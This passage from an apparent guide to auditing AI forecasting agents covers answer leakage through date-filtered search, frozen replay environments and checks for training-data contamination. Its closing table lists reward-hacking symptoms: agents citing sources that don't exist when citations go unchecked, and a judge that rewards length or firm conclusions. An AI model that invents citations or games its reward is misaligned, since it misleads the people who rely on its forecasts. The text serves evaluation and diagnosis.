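Tests on past events give the auditor outcomes immediately, but the agent may find the answers while it searches. Many developers use a search engine's date filter to limit this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer directly.

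Later information got into the search results in several ways. Websites update old pages, put links to new stories beside old articles, or display the wrong date. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. For a question asked in 2021 about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline running to 2025 that mentioned no war.

Pages that leak the answer can make a harmful citation bonus look beneficial. On 93 questions with at least one such page, El Lahib and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.24 when a model read only pages without leaks, and 0.11 when it read pages with major leaks. If the bonus makes an agent search more and find pages with major leaks on 40% of questions instead of 30%, its average score improves from 0.201 to 0.188. This false gain of 0.013 is about five times the loss from distorting forecasts by 0.05.

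Leaks can also hide a distortion, because an agent that has found the answer reports a probability close to 0 or 1 with or without the bonus.

A replayable environment limits leaks of later information by saving the evidence and letting the agent search only what was available on a chosen date. BTF-3 gives each question a frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages, and its server blocks documents from after the question's cutoff. But the order of the search results may still hint at later events. FutureSearch's search tool runs a live search and then removes pages that are not in its archive, so today's search engine still ranks the old pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked near the top, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas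 war only in 2023.

*Forecast-Dojo* avoids this by searching its own index of 18.8 million news articles and applying the date limit before it ranks them. Its forecasts stop two days before a question closes, and a language model screens each question's evidence for leaks. An article could still get through if its publisher updated it without changing the date.

The two environments suit different parts of an audit. *Forecast-Dojo* has 1,338 events for training and 230 later ones for testing, so a developer can retrain an agent on one set and audit it on the other. Only 40 of the test events are yes-or-no questions, which is just enough to compare reports but far too few to compare Brier scores. Each event has several forecast dates, but these share one outcome, so they don't count as separate questions. BTF-3 is better for checking calibration because it has many more yes-or-no questions.

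Neither environment can remove what a model learned in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to know about events after October 2025 when it forecast questions from that month. FutureSearch used four checks on a later model, Claude Opus 5:

- it asked the model about recent results that are hard to guess, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby;
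- it tested whether the model did unusually well on questions close to the end of its training data;
- it looked for an unusual number of near-certain forecasts;
- it checked the dates of the sources behind the model's biggest successes.

None revealed leaked outcomes, though FutureSearch notes that more recent knowledge could still have made the model's research better targeted.

An auditor can avoid the problem of leaked answers by comparing reports on open questions first, then using past events for calibration. If the bonus seems to improve accuracy only on past events, leaked answers are a likely reason.

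### Signs, likely causes and fixes

| Sign | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reports move away from 50% in both directions | The judge prefers firm conclusions | Have a separate model write the explanation, and train the forecaster on accuracy alone |
| Reports move towards the side with more sources | Support is easier to find on that side | Reward one source on each side, and accept the record of a search that found nothing |
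| Many reports sit at exactly 0.80, with few just below | A bonus or filter starts at 0.80 | Remove the threshold from training and apply it only when the agent is in use |
| Reports become too extreme even without the bonus | Training divides rewards by their spread | Subtract the group's average without dividing |
| More citations point to sources that don't exist | The reward counts citations without checking them | Pay only for sources that the checker has opened, and penalize confirmed inventions |
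| The judge flags more citations, but people find no more inventions | The judge makes more mistakes on the rewarded version | Measure the judge's errors separately for each version |
| Shortening an explanation lowers its grade but doesn't change the reader's probability | The judge rewards length | Limit the length, or reward improvements in a reader's accuracy |
| Accuracy improves on past events but not on new ones | The agent finds or remembers outcomes | Use a frozen archive and questions from after the model's training data ends |
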